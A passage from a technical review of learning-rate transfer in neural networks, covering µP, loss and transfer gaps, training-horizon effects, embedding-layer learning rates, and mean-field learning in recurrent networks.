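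The description of a spectrum as a fixed bulk with a few outliers requires a small number of outputs. Each output channel contributes its own direction to every update, so a network with one output can have one dominant outlier. In a residual network of width 256 trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the entire bulk moved and grew a tail to the right. The effect was stronger in GPT-style models with widths of 192 to 1,536 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each with its own output. After training on four billion tokens of C4, their spectra no longer fit the description.

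Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon offer a simplified model of the second situation, a linear network whose number of outputs C grows in proportion to the input dimension D. In a two-layer network after one gradient step, the largest eigenvalue exceeds its infinite-width value by a fraction of about

(1/ν)(√χ + χ/(γ₀²(1 + √χ))), where ν = N/D and χ = C/D.

For χ = 1 and ν = 10, this is 15 percent at γ₀ = 1 and about 66 percent at γ₀ = 0.3. The eigenvalue that limits the learning rate can therefore still be stable across widths, but only if the networks are wide enough and learn features strongly enough. Extending the calculation to more steps would require tracking correlations that develop between layers.

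### How fast the best learning rate settles

The best learning rate converges as width grows, but a small model is not necessarily a good place to search for it. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) compares the loss gap with the transfer gap. The loss gap is the difference between the best loss at width n and the best loss at infinite width. The transfer gap is the extra loss of an infinitely wide network when it uses the best learning rate for width n instead of its own. Near its minimum, the loss is quadratic in the learning rate, so the transfer gap is proportional to the square of the error in the learning rate.

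Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast if the transfer gap shrinks faster than the loss gap, and prove that tuning on small models beats tuning directly exactly when transfer is fast. Suppose the loss gap and the error in the learning rate both fall as 1/n and a training run takes time proportional to n². With a computing budget F, the remaining loss gap then falls as F^(−0.4) with direct tuning and as F^(−0.5) with transfer. Reducing it tenfold takes about 316 times the computation with direct tuning and 100 times with transfer.

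µP does not guarantee fast transfer. In one experiment, a two-layer rectifier network trained with Adam had to decide whether a point in 64 dimensions lay inside or outside a sphere, a function that takes a very wide network of this kind to represent. The best learning rate kept drifting as the width grew, and the estimated transfer gap shrank no faster than the loss gap. In another, where the target depended on a few directions of the input, the best rate seemed to have settled and then jumped at width 8,192. A sweep over smaller networks would have given a confident wrong answer.

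Learning rates transferred better across widths in language models. Ghosh and colleagues trained four-layer Llama-style transformers on WikiText with Adam, at widths n from 128 to 2,048. The learning rate tuned at width 128 was essentially optimal at every width, while the reducible part of the loss fell only as n^(−0.52), or about fourfold over this range.

To find out why, they split the loss reduction at each step into contributions from different directions in the weight matrices. The 60 leading directions per matrix produced most of the reduction, in nearly the same amount at every width. The other directions accounted for the benefit of width and were less sensitive to the learning rate. These measurements on language models support the explanation that the spectral theory suggests, though Ghosh and colleagues describe their evidence as qualitative. The explanation also predicts that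 learning rates transfer less well with the Muon optimizer, which orthogonalises its updates and so spreads the loss reduction over many directions. With Muon the best rate shifted more, and the rate tuned at width 128 gave clearly worse results in wide models.

### Longer training and the limits of µP

Most of the theory keeps the number of training steps fixed while the width n grows, but practitioners train larger models for longer. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, prove fast transfer when the number of steps T grows more slowly than √n. Their network has one trainable matrix between two fixed random ones, which makes training equivalent to linear regression on fixed features. Over many steps, the best learning rate makes the errors in the fastest and slowest directions of the data shrink equally fast.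 If these errors shrink at rates 1 and 0.25, a learning rate of 1.6 multiplies both by 0.6 in magnitude at every step. Finite width changes the rates by order 1/√n, and the ratio of the transfer gap to the loss gap is of order T/√n. Ignoring constants, this ratio is 0.1 for 10 steps at width 10,000, and the proof no longer applies at 100 steps.

Sakai and Imaizumi also give a counterexample with a fixed number of steps. If all directions in the data are learned at the same rate, the right learning rate removes the whole error in one step at infinite width. At width n, the disturbance leaves a fraction of order 1/√n of the error after each step, so the loss after T steps is of order n^(−T). Using the narrow network's best rate in the infinitely wide network leaves a loss of the same order. The best rate converges as fast as in the other cases, but transfer is not fast because the loss gap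 between the two widths is as small as the loss left by transfer.

Practical training takes far more steps than the proof covers. In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) trained models for 80,000 steps, and √n exceeds 80,000 only when the width n is above 6.4 billion. They found that the best learning rate for nGPT, a transformer that rescales its weights and activations to length 1, changed with both width and training duration.

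µP assumes that each weight update lines up fully with the activations that it will meet. An update's effect then grows in proportion to the width, and the learning rate of the hidden matrices has to fall as 1/n. Without any alignment, 1/√n would do. Measurements on nGPT showed partial alignment, so Shigida and colleagues chose n^(−3/4). This transferred across width somewhat better than µP. They also found that the best rate falls as the number of training tokens to the power −1/3, so training on eight times as much text calls for half the learning rate. A limit taken at fixed training time does not predict such a rule.

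The same group reviewed a dispute about whether learning rates transfer across depth. Researchers agree that they do when each block is scaled by 1/L, but have reported conflicting results for 1/√L in transformers. The mean-field theory gives a reason to expect problems with 1/√L, because the weights inside the blocks stop learning in the infinite-depth limit, but it does not determine whether the best learning rate changes at practical depths.

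In language models, most of µP's practical advantage may come from how it sets the learning rate of the embedding layer, which looks up a vector for each token. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, compared µP with standard scaling in GPT models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay. The two differ in four respects, and training models with all 16 combinations showed that the embedding learning rate was the decisive one. Hidden layers add up n terms, so their learning rate has to fall as 1/n. Standard scaling applies the same reduction to every layer, including the embedding, which does not sum over the width and does not need it. Going from width 256 to 4,096 therefore cuts the embedding's learning rate 16-fold.

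Removing this one reduction made standard scaling transfer about as well as µP, while imposing it on µP brought back the instabilities of standard scaling. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that real training violates several assumptions behind µP, including a fixed dataset, few steps compared with the width, and full alignment. Successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that a language model is close to its mean-field limit. Some of the success comes from giving each layer a sensible learning rate, which does not require the detailed dynamics to converge.

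### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network with strong random connections has chaotic activity. Vaidya (2026), in *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, solved mean-field equations for learning in such a network and compared the solution with simulations. Training slowly changes only the output weights so that the network produces a constant target, and fixed random connections feed the output back to the units. The recurrent weights stay random and independent, so this is one of the cases that need no Monte Carlo sampling.

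The output y obeys

y(t) = α ∫₀ᵗ (y\* − y(s)) C(t, s) ds,

where α is the learning rate, y\* the target and C(t, s) the average product of the units' activations at two times. C weights past updates as the feature kernel does in a feedforward network. Chaos makes C decay quickly, but the growing output drives all the units in a consistent way and keeps part of the correlation alive. At a critical output the chaotic fluctuations stop. For a connection strength of 1.3, where chaos starts above 1, this happens when y reaches 0.2 times the square root of the number of units. The learning rate does not affect this value, only the time it takes to reach it.

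The predicted output agreed quantitatively with the simulations throughout learning. Vaidya's solution assumes that learning is much slower than the network's activity, and the recurrent weights never change, so the result is little evidence about recurrent networks trained by backpropagation. However, the study compared computed dynamics with simulated ones, which tests on large transformers have not done.
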